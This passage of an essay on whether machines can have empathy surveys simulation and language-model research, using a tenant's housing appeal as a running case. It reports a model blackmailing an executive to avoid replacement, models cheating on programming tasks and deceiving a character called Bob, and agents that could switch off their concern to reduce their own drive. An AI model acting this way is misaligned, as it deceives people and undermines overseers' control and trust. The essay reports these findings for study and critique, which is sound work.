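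In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested one such connection in simulation. They based the simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, which has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, a High agent has a 10% chance of becoming Low unless it gets food, and a Low agent stays Low until it gets food. The run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

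The Possessor learns by trial and error to reduce a number called its *drive*, D, which is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low. Its reward at each step is proportional to how much D has fallen. To couple the agents, Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner).

Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. Passing food reduces the coupled drive by about 1.5, which is half the difference between Low and High. It also leaves the Possessor with a 10% chance of becoming Low, which adds about 0.3 to the expected drive, so passing is worthwhile. Without the coupling, passing would carry the same risk but wouldn't reduce the Possessor's drive. If both agents are Low, the Possessor gains more by eating first.

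Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor.

| Version | Observes the Partner's energy | Coupled to the Partner's drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food more often when the Partner was Low |

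Only the two coupled versions kept both agents going for long. The same was true in a corridor, where the Possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to the other, and in an open field, where both agents could move. In the field, an agent that ran too low on energy could not move until the other fed it.

The cognitive version's failure was predictable because nothing about the Partner affected its reward, and Yoshida and Man had already worked out that an uncoupled Possessor should always eat. The simulation illustrates Bostrom's point that better information need not change a system's goals, but it adds little independent evidence for that point.

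"Affective empathy" is also too strong a name for one term in a formula. An economist could use the same formula to describe someone who feels none of the Partner's hunger but gives the Partner's welfare half the weight of her own, which is closer to empathic concern. Vulnerability also matters little here, because the formula would still give the agent a reason to pass food without D(Possessor).

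Vulnerability might still help a machine to *recognise* need. In an earlier paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) took the Partner's true state directly from the simulator. In the later work, the Possessor had to infer it. A fixed function, the same for both agents, turned each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's.

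In the corridor, the coupled versions with this training lasted about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for the cognitive versions. A Partner that starts at its ideal energy level and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps, so reading its hunger made almost no difference to how the cognitive Possessor treated it. Coupled versions with an untrained decoder still lasted 1,100 to 1,600 steps. Yoshida and Man had not expected this and say it needs further study.

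The method depends on both agents expressing hunger in the same way, and neither can hide it. A housing officer who goes quiet when he is content, and who reads other people by his own behaviour, would mistake a tenant's furious silence for contentment.

### Borrowed values

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried a different approach, based on the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. In ordinary deep Q-learning, a neural network learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Bussmann and colleagues had their robot also imagine swapping places with another agent, then use its own Q to estimate how good that position would be. They trained a second network, which chooses the robot's actions, towards this target:

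target = β × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) × γ × max Q(s′ swapped, a′).

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" means the value of the best next action a′. The number γ makes later rewards count for less. The *selfishness* β runs from 0, where the robot considers only the other agent's position as the robot imagines it, to 1, where the robot considers only itself.

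In one experiment, a robot and a human collect batteries. The first battery is worth 1.0 to whoever collects it, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. If the robot has four and the human has none, a fifth is worth 0.6 to the robot, but it would be worth 1.0 to the robot if it were in the human's position. If we ignore later rewards and assume that the human will pick up the battery if the robot leaves it, a robot with β = 0.5 compares 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for taking it with 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 for leaving it, and leaves it. A robot with β = 0.75 compares 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 with 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25, and takes it.

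The simulated robots behaved much like this. They collected fewer batteries as β fell, and the division was most equal at 0.5. In another experiment, a robot shared a room with a cat, and each could injure the other in a collision. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often. They also took longer to learn to survive, partly because a robot that injured the cat removed the only danger in the room. A fixed penalty for injuring the cat also worked, but a designer has to think of each such penalty in advance.

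The approach works here because the robot and the human value batteries equally and injury is bad for both the robot and the cat. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot might benefit from plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not, and that one person may love a food that disgusts another.

The tenant's case shows how badly the method can go wrong. By the office's weights, the distant flat scores +0.5 and the flat near her sister scores +0.125. By her own weights, they score −0.4 and +0.05. Suppose the program gets a small payoff of its own, worth 0.2, from choosing the near flat. A completely selfish program would give her that flat. With β = 0.5, the program scores the near flat at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.125, or about 0.16, and the distant one at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it gives her the distant flat. Making the program less selfish has left her worse off, because it made the imagine-self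 mistake of judging her feelings by the office's weights and then gave that judgment more influence over the decision.

The obvious remedy is to learn the other agent's values. *EMOTE* (2023) describes an agent that infers another agent's rewards from its behaviour, then learns from a weighted sum of those rewards and its own. In one test, the agent can press a button to open a door for the other, though this lowers its own reward. But past behaviour is often ambiguous, so the office would still do better to ask the tenant.

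When a decision affects several people, the machine also needs a way to combine their interests. Bussmann and colleagues suggest averaging the estimated values of everyone else's position, or using only the lowest. An average could justify the tenant's loss if the family of five gained enough, while using the lowest value would favour whoever was worst off.

### Making a model represent itself and others alike

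Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, worked directly on a language model's internal numbers. They took the idea of self-other overlap from brain research. Unusually altruistic people show more similar brain activity when they are in distress and when someone else is, while people with psychopathic traits show less similar responses to their own pain and other people's. These findings are correlations, so they do not show that creating overlap would make anyone kinder.

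The researchers used pairs of sentences that differed only in who they were about. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob has that goal and the model has to suggest a room to him. They ran the model on both sentences, measured the average squared difference between the two sets of internal numbers at one layer, and adjusted the model to reduce that difference.

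To test the result, they told each model that it wanted to steal an expensive object and keep others from getting it. Bob then asked which room the expensive object was in. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counted as deception. The table shows how often each model deceived Bob.

| Model | Before | After an instruction to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
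| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The effect also carried over to some new situations. In a story about a treasure hunt, the deception rate of the two larger models fell from about 100% to zero, while Mistral's stayed close to 100%. The larger models' scores on a general ability test fell slightly.

These are large changes from a small amount of training, but they are changes in honesty, not empathy. Bob wants the same thing the model has been told to want, so a model that answers him as it would answer itself sends him to the right room, whether or not it has become more honest in general. If Bob wanted something else, treating him as itself could lead the model to give the wrong answer, much as happened with borrowed values. An assistant also needs to distinguish itself from the user, so that when the tenant asks it to book her a medical appointment,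 it books the appointment for her and not for itself.

Coplan's third condition, self-other differentiation, gives a reason to doubt that more overlap always means more empathy. Carauleanu and colleagues anticipated this problem and gave the models a story in which Bob and the model had seen the same object in different places, then asked where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time. The models had not confused themselves with Bob about where the object was, but the test did not measure whether they could keep his fears or wishes apart from their own.

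It is also unclear how much of the drop in deception is due to the overlap. Gemma's deception rate fell by 90 percentage points, but the researchers' main measure of overlap across the whole model did not change. They found an increase only when they looked at a different set of layers. But in a separate simulation of two agents moving around a small space, honest agents had reliably more overlap than deceptive ones, and overlap training made deceptive agents behave more like honest ones. Carauleanu and colleagues accept that all their tests were simple, and want to try the method on models that hide their intentions for longer.

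### Emotion ratings and punishment

Language models may already respond to how one person treats another. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in a game that economists use to study moral outrage. One player divides 30 points between himself and a receiver. An observer with 10 points can then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Neither the observer nor the receiver gains points from this.

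The researchers ran 4,068 simulated participants based on the four models and compared them with 1,017 people. Both groups rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were after seeing the division and again after deciding what to do. The models' ratings of unfair divisions were more negative than people's, and the models punished those divisions more often. People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rates jumped as soon as the division went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. The cost generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished *more* when punishment cost more.

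The link between reported feeling and punishment was also stronger in the models than in people, except in GPT-3.5. After adjusting for cost, the correlation between how pleasant a participant's feelings were and how often they punished was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people. To test whether emotion was causing the punishment, Liu and colleagues ran the game without the ratings. Both people and models punished less. The drop was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people.

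Liu and colleagues call this causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions, but a simpler explanation is possible. Once a model has written that it feels very bad about a division, that rating becomes part of the text it continues, and punishment is more consistent with it. Asking about emotion may also suggest that the division is something to be upset about. The experiment shows that asking for a rating changes the choice, but not that an emotion existed before the model was asked. In Marks and Vollberg's gambling experiments, models' isolated ratings predicted their choices poorly, so ratings and choices aren't always closely linked.

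The low sensitivity to cost is also hard to interpret, because points are useless to a model. Man and Damasio could say that a machine with nothing at stake would be expected to behave this way. Even real outrage would do little for the receiver, who ends up with the same number of points. A system outraged on the tenant's behalf might fine the housing office but leave her in the distant flat.

Models' ratings of their own happiness also rise and fall with their results. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, gamble for points and rate their happiness every few rounds. Like people, the models gave higher ratings after gains than after losses, but their baseline ratings were higher than those of the 747 people in the comparison group. The models may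 have learned to report being cheerful from how assistants are supposed to talk.

### Emotion vectors inside a language model

Researchers can get round some of the problems with ratings by measuring and changing a model's internal numbers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it. They recorded the model's internal numbers as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave an *emotion vector* for each emotion, a pattern that is stronger when that emotion is relevant to the text.

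The vectors respond to more than emotional words. The researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about having taken a painkiller, and the "afraid" vector became stronger as the dose rose to a dangerous level. They also wrote a message to suggest desperation without naming it, from someone who had been out of work for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. The "loving" vector was active just before the model answered this message and the other emotional messages in the set.

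To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity a preference score, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. When they strengthened the "blissful" vector while the model was reading about an activity, that activity's score rose by an average of 212 points. Strengthening "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. Before these changes, being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

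Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes more worrying effects. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. It did so more often when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and less often when they strengthened "calm". Strengthening "desperate" also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning remained composed.

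Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that changing these patterns affects the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million parameters. In *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), researchers used such patterns to change the emotion expressed in texts in several languages, although the method worked less well in Hindi.

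So something inside these models works in part as emotions do in people, responding to a situation and changing what the model prefers and does. Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply subjective experience. They also found no evidence of a mood that persists in the model's activity as a person's might, though the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation. Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether the findings can teach us anything about emotion in biological brains.

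Because the same vectors track any character's emotions, the "desperate" vector was active in the blackmail test while the model read the executive's pleading emails, and again while it decided what to do in its own role. This resembles the overlap that Carauleanu and colleagues tried to create. Such an overlap might help a model respond to the tenant's desperation, but it might also cause something like emotional contagion, in which reading a hundred desperate letters makes the model more likely to cut corners. The experiments described here changed the vectors artificially, so they don't show that either effect occurs when a housing office uses a model ordinarily.

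### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks developers should give AI something like a mother's instincts. He fears that AI will become much more intelligent than people, and the only example he can think of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He argues that if AI cared about people as a mother cares about her child, it would not want to stop caring, even if it could.

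Hinton has described an aim more than a design, and he does not claim to know how to achieve it. The philosopher Paul Thagard replied that the proposal is implausible because AI lacks the biochemistry behind the emotions that maternal care requires. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes a Psychology Today reply that builds on Montemayor's work with Halpern and Fairweather. According to this reply, Thagard is right, but biochemistry is not the only issue. A mother's care is unconditional, while simulated emotions often serve some other purpose. Real care also depends on emotional beings responding to each other, which a simulation cannot do.

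Thagard's objection is strong if Hinton wants a machine to *feel* what a mother feels, but weaker if he only needs one that reliably protects people. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents fed their partners without hormones, and the emotion vectors affect a model's choices without them too. These results show that another's state can influence a machine's behaviour without biochemistry, but neither comes close to showing that a very intelligent system would go on caring about people.

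The point about strategy is harder to answer. A coupled Possessor passes food because doing so reduces its own drive, so its help could be described as a way of looking after itself. A designer could give the machine the Partner's welfare as a final goal. Its help would then not be strategic in the relevant sense, though it might still lack the mutual response that Montemayor's side of the argument requires.

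Maternal care would also be an odd model for a housing office. A mother favours her own children over other people's, and it isn't obvious whether the system's "child" would be the tenant, the family of five or the office that pays for it. Mothers overrule small children for their own good, but the tenant is an adult, and she was angry because somebody had decided for her.

### A machine that could suffer

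If Man and Damasio's project succeeded completely, things could go badly for the machines it produced. If a robot really suffered when it was damaged or when it saw a tenant in distress, we would have a duty to it not to make it suffer without good reason. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. His main worry is that people could create an enormous amount of suffering before they knew how to recognise it.

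Copying makes the problem larger, because a program that shared tenants' distress, unlike a single officer who did, could run in every housing office in the country at once. Training could be worse than use. Yoshida and Man trained their corridor agents for a million steps at a time. If an uncoupled Possessor let its Partner run out of energy every 350 steps or so, the Partner would starve nearly 3,000 times in one training run. Hardly anyone would think these agents suffered, since they are small networks tracking a few numbers. But Man and Damasio hope to build machines that do feel, and a designer who gets closer to that goal has less excuse for ignoring the starvations.

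A machine with its own needs can also come into conflict with the people it is supposed to help. For example, the Possessor eats first when both agents are Low. A robot that has to keep itself intact has a reason to resist being switched off. A system that competes with tenants for electricity or repairs would be a poor choice for deciding who gets a flat.

Supporters of vulnerable machines could reply that an indifferent superintelligence might do more harm than a suffering one would endure. This would be a serious argument if suffering were the only route to concern, but in the simulations the useful part of the formula is the weight on the Partner's state. A machine with no needs of its own could learn from people's reports what harms them and give those reports weight. If it felt nothing, its concern would be only functional, but the office could use it without creating another being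 that could suffer.

### Distress without help

The other objection is that feeling someone's distress can lead people to escape instead of help. In a 1981 experiment, Daniel Batson and colleagues had students watch a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Most students helped when refusing meant they had to keep watching. When they could leave early, most of those whom the researchers had led to see Elaine as similar to themselves still helped, while most of the others left. Batson concluded that concern for Elaine and a wish to end one's own discomfort are different motives, because leaving satisfies only the second. Other psychologists have questioned how cleanly such experiments separate the two.

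Yoshida and Man's Possessor has no way to leave. If it could switch off its coupling to the Partner and eat at the same time, doing so while the Partner was Low would reduce its drive by about 1.5. Passing food reduces its drive by the same amount, but carries a 10% risk of the Possessor becoming Low itself. An agent that learned only to reduce its drive would therefore learn to switch off the coupling instead of passing food.

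A program that shared tenants' distress might try to avoid it by sending difficult cases to another department or by not reading past the first page of letters. It could also benefit from discouraging complaints, as could a program rewarded for satisfaction scores.

Designers can try to block these escapes by preventing the program from changing its own inputs and by having someone else ask the tenant how she is. A better defence is to give the program the goal of improving her actual situation, rather than reducing a signal of distress inside the machine. A program with that goal would have no reason to switch off its forecast of her anger, because the forecast would help it find her a better flat. It would still have to learn about her situation from evidence, which can be misleading. The office could test the program by giving it the case of a tenant who has stopped complaining but still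 lives across town from the sister who depends on her, and checking whether it keeps looking for a flat near the sister.

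## What difference does it make to the person affected?

Suppose the tenant appeals. She writes that the points table may suit most people but her case is different, because her sister can't manage alone and the office made her a promise. The office turns her down. Does it matter to her whether an officer spent an hour on her letter or a program compared it with ten thousand others, if the answer would have been the same?

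### The right to be an exception

Kidder and colleagues argue that when a person claims her case is different, refusing to make the effort to consider her claim wrongs her, even if it would have turned out to be an excuse. The office owes her serious attention, but it may still turn her down.

The idea of a right to be an exception comes from Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. A data-driven rule is one that a lender, court or employer derives from records of past cases. Every such rule misjudges somebody, and two reasonable rules can disagree about the same loan applicant. Cen and Raghavan want decision-makers to consider whether someone is an exception before harming them, though they don't claim that everyone is one. The more harm a mistake would do, the surer they want the decision-maker to be that the rule fits that person.

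The legal precedents are death penalty cases. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. It held that respect for humanity requires a court to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. Cen and Raghavan also cite *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), which imposed a similar requirement because an execution is so serious and can't be undone. The office can always move the tenant again, so these cases support her much less than they support a prisoner facing death. But a mistake could leave her sister without help for months, which is enough harm to justify reading the letter.

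Kidder and colleagues argue that a correct verdict isn't enough, using the example of a lender that grants or refuses loans at random. By luck, it might lend to an applicant whose poor credit history has an innocent explanation. She would get the correct result, but her explanation would have had nothing to do with it. They conclude that a decision honours the right only if the details of the person's case help cause it.

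A points table that has no column for the sister fails this test, just as the lottery does, but a language model can pass it. If the office deletes the paragraph about the sister and the model's recommendation changes, the sister played a causal part. Kidder and colleagues accept that models are nothing like a lottery and that a good enough one could take a detailed appeal into account. They still object that a model can only judge the tenant "on paper", by her resemblance to other people, while an officer can imagine being her and notice what sets her apart.

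A 2023 study by Tomer Ullman provides some evidence that language models overlook what is unusual about a case. In a standard test of theory of mind, someone sees a closed container with the wrong label and forms a false belief about what is inside. Ullman found that models predicted the same false belief even when the container was transparent or the person couldn't read the label. Their answers fit the familiar version of the story but ignored the detail that changed it. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

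The obvious objection to Kidder and colleagues is that human officials often fail to consider cases properly too. An officer with forty appeals to clear by Friday may skim them all. Kidder and colleagues concede that people avoid empathising because it is hard work, that they do it less readily for outsiders, and that it can make them too willing to excuse others. A model might judge more accurately. But Kidder and colleagues answer that working to understand somebody is a way of respecting her, and that accuracy can't replace respect.

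They leave open whether the effort has value in itself or only as a way of finding things out. If only the findings matter, the office should use whichever method reveals more, which may be the model. If the effort has value in itself, the tenant loses something when a model takes over, however accurate it is. Even then, the office can't satisfy her by having a person sign a decision he hasn't thought about, because an officer who skims her letter gives her neither accuracy nor effort.

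Exceptions can also be written into the rules, which takes neither empathy nor a language model. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a study of tenant-screening algorithms by Kiviat, Greene and Yoon, who interviewed landlords and screening executives. They found that the rules included exceptions, which matter to people whose past would otherwise shut them out of housing. The office could likewise write a rule that sends anyone with a dependent relative to a separate list. That would help the tenant, but not someone whose reason for an exception nobody had anticipated.

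### Being heard when it changes nothing

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker found that people in a dispute judged a procedure fairer if it let them present their own case. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued this because it gave them some influence over the result. If so, people should see no value in a hearing that can't affect the result.

In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had 179 students carry out a work task to a goal that the experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer make any difference, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. A sense of control explained only part of the benefit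 of speaking.

Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler had already proposed an explanation for the rest. They suggested that people take the way an authority treats them as a sign of whether they count as full members of the group. If so, the tenant would mind not being consulted because of what it implies about her standing in the group, as well as because it lost her the flat.

The finding could tempt the office to abuse it by choosing the flats first, inviting tenants to talk about them afterwards, and collecting better fairness ratings without changing any decision. Work by Robert Folger suggests that the better ratings may not last, because people who see that their opinion changed nothing can be more resentful than people who were never asked. A student who gives an opinion once about a laboratory task is also in a very different position from a woman who may lose daily contact with her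 sister.

A hearing before the decision can make the parties feel heard, and it may also change the decision. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, discuss how judges learn their work. Judge Norton recalls that her training covered how to make the parties feel heard. She also says she has been surprised by how often she expected to rule one way and ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments.

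### When an algorithm decides

Early experiments on algorithmic decisions found that people's reactions depended on the kind of decision. In 2018, Min Kyung Lee asked people to imagine a manager or an algorithm assigning work, scheduling shifts, hiring staff or evaluating performance. People thought the two were about equally fair at assigning and scheduling, but they thought the algorithm was less fair at hiring and evaluation, where they also trusted it less and felt worse about it. Some found it demeaning to have a machine evaluate them.

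The office might see allocating flats as scheduling, since it has to match households to addresses. The tenant would probably see her appeal as an evaluation, because somebody has to judge whether her reasons are good enough. Lee's results suggest that she could accept a program that allocates flats but resent one that decides her appeal.

Reuben Binns and colleagues studied explanations in the same year, using imaginary decisions about matters such as loans, insurance and promotion. They varied how they explained the computer's decision, for example by listing how much each fact had counted or by describing a similar past case. No style was clearly best. Some participants objected to any calculation about a person, however well explained, and the paper takes its title from one who complained of "reducing a human being to a percentage".

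Both teams had in mind systems that produced a score and could not discuss it. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) asked what would happen if the machine could hold a hearing. People in their experiments thought legal proceedings were less fair before an AI judge than before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to understand. The preference for human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about their accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that only a human could understand the parties' perspective.

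If that is right, some of the resistance could fade as people come to trust the systems' accuracy. But these participants were judging imaginary cases, and someone who has just lost an appeal may be less willing to believe the machine listened. The question is becoming practical. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, has developed an AI arbitration platform, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026).

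### Sympathy and the law

Being heard might also help the tenant because her story moves the person who hears it. Experiments with judges show how much difference that can make.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the briefs described a more or a less sympathetic defendant. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants.

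Only 31 judges took part, so that figure is a rough estimate. In their written reasons, they discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention what the defendant was like.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o. Its decisions were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy, like those of the law students who had done the experiment and unlike those of the judges. Posner and Saran tried to change this by rewording their instructions, as described in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

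The columnist Jason Willick, whom Norton and Rapoport quote, wrote that this difference shows either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom", and that the two may be the same thing.

On the first reading, the judges made a mistake that the model avoided. Rachlinski (2015) points out in *Heart Versus Head* that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards the parties. A defendant can fairly complain if he loses his appeal because the judges find him less likeable, but he can't contest this because their written reasons don't mention their feelings about him.

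Posner and Saran prefer the second reading. They argue that human judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result is a strength, though it looks like a weakness. Their evidence is that GPT-4o decided like a student, and few people would want students to replace judges. But experienced judges might be better than students in most respects and worse in this one. Showing that sympathy improved the judges' decisions would require a separate reason to think the sympathetic defendant deserved to do better, and the facts the researchers chose to evoke sympathy were legally irrelevant.

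A second experiment suggests that the contrast between feeling judges and unfeeling machines doesn't always hold. According to *AI jako soudce*, in the magazine Computertrends, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 federal judges. It concerned which state's law should apply to a car accident. GPT-5 always reached the result the researchers considered correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. This time, neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

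Other models did much worse than GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but o4-mini scored 79% and GPT-4.1 only 50%. Strict legalism is therefore not something that every language model has. (The low scores don't show that those models were exercising judgement, since they may simply have got the law wrong.)

The judges' 52% is also hard to interpret. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains that some cases fell under a fixed rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The rest fell under a looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers assumed that this was the state where both parties lived. A judge who weighed the relationships differently would be marked wrong on the law, although a standard exists partly to leave room for such weighing.

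For the tenant, the results depend on what she wants the decision-maker to notice. If she hopes that an officer will like her and bend the rules, a model like GPT-4o will disappoint her, though the family of five may be glad that it follows them. But her sister's dependence and the promise are both reasons for a different flat. A model can give such facts weight without any sympathy if they count under the office's policy. If the policy doesn't mention them, a strict model may dismiss them, just as GPT-4o dismissed the defendant's character, while an officer might see that the policy's writer had overlooked something.

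A model that ignores sympathy may still respond to things that shouldn't count. Scottish Legal News reports research from Maynooth University and University College Dublin in which the quality of the legal argument swayed every major AI model tested as a judge. Some of that influence is proper, since better arguments should persuade. But if the family of five has a lawyer and the tenant writes her own letter, a model could favor the family because their lawyer put the case better.

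In the 2026 lecture that the University of Chicago Law School describes, Posner gave other reasons for keeping human judges. He argued that a model can produce a plausible argument for its decision, but nobody can be sure that the argument led to the decision. This applies to the human judges too, given what their written reasons left out. He also said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Kidder and colleagues say a coin toss can't honour a person's claim to be an exception, so Posner's preference makes more sense as a demand for somebody who can answer for the result. The tenant can ask an officer to justify himself, complain to the officer's manager, or vote against the council that employs him.

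### Sympathetic letters from a machine

The office has to tell her its decision, and a language model will probably write a letter that she likes better than the officer's. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), three models and a group of people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people looking for support. Other people rated how empathic the replies were. The models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the human writers 3.71. The human replies averaged 234 words and those from Llama 3.1 averaged 147, so length alone doesn't explain the models' higher ratings.

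The result is typical. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews: all 19 comparisons in one favoured AI, as did 13 of the 15 studies in the other.

They then sorted the language of the replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person had said, validating her feelings, giving advice or describing a similar experience. Most of the models' replies followed one pattern, while human replies varied more. These model replies began by paraphrasing and validating, sometimes added an expression of feeling or encouragement, and then gave advice and information. The full version of this pattern matched 83–90% of the models' replies in the first study and, where it matched, accounted for 81–92% of the text. In a second study, it matched 60–83% of replies from newer models.

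The template leaves out personal experiences and most questions. In the first study, 17% of the human replies described an experience of the writer's own, but none of the models' replies did. That omission is right, since any such story from a model would be false. But the models also seldom asked a question. The model that asked most often did so in 11% of its replies, and the one that asked least often did so in under 1%. A letter that tells the tenant her frustration is understandable will probably please a reader, but asking how much her sister depends on her could get her a different flat.

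The raters also judged each reply as outsiders, and had no reason to mind that other people would get much the same reply. The tenant may think less of her letter if she finds that her neighbour's follows the same sequence.

### What the label changes

People react differently to a reply when they know that a machine wrote it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* summarises nine studies by Matan Rubin and colleagues, published in 2025, with more than 6,000 participants. People described emotional experiences and received replies written by AI. The researchers told half of them that the reply came from another person. Those who believed this rated the replies as more empathic than those who knew that AI had written them.

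The size of the difference depended on what the reply expressed. The label hardly mattered when the researchers had the AI concentrate on showing that it understood, but people rated replies that expressed shared feeling or concern higher if they believed a person had sent them. Participants therefore seem to have drawn the same distinctions as the psychologists, accepting that a machine might understand them but doubting that it felt anything or cared.

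Some participants could choose between an immediate reply from AI and a later one from a human. Many were willing to wait for the human, and some waited just to have a human read what they had written, without getting a reply. Similarly, the students valued speaking even after the experimenter had set their goal. People seem to value being read by someone even when nothing follows from it.

In the Social Science Research Institute's *Q&A*, Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger of Penn State describe an "AI empathy choice paradox". People in their experiments usually chose to receive empathy from a human, yet rated AI's replies as better and said they felt more heard by them. Trained crisis responders also scored below AI most of the time. People who used AI often were no more likely to choose its empathy.

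These results conflict less than they seem to, because Rubin's participants rated the same words under different labels, while at Penn State the AI and the humans wrote different words. An AI label can lower a reply's rating and still leave it above that of a clumsier reply from a person. People may also want something from the exchange that ratings of the words don't capture, just as a parent may value their child's drawing more than a better one from a shop.

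### Nothing shared, nothing spent

In 2023, the psychologist Anat Perry offered two explanations for why empathy from AI loses its appeal once people know its source. Tagesson and Stenseke quote and reject both.

Perry's first explanation is that once the tenant knows a model wrote the letter, she can no longer believe that anyone shares her disappointment. Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doubts it, and therapy can help someone who distrusts therapists. They add that attitudes change, and cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which people who expected a chatbot to have caring motives found it more empathetic than people who expected manipulation or no motive at all.

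Tagesson and Stenseke's reply answers the claim that AI's empathy is worthless *because* people think it is, but not the claim that people think so because it's true. A parent whose child doubts their empathy really does feel for the child, whereas Tagesson and Stenseke themselves doubt that AI can share experiences. If people's attitudes don't settle whether empathy is genuine, a high rating can't show that it is, and neither can an experiment that raises the rating by telling people the chatbot cares.

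Perry's second explanation is that a model gives up nothing to express empathy. Human empathy takes time and emotional energy, which are limited, so a friend who gives some to the tenant shows that she matters more to him than whatever else he might have done. A model's letter doesn't show this, because the model can send the same letter to everyone in the city.

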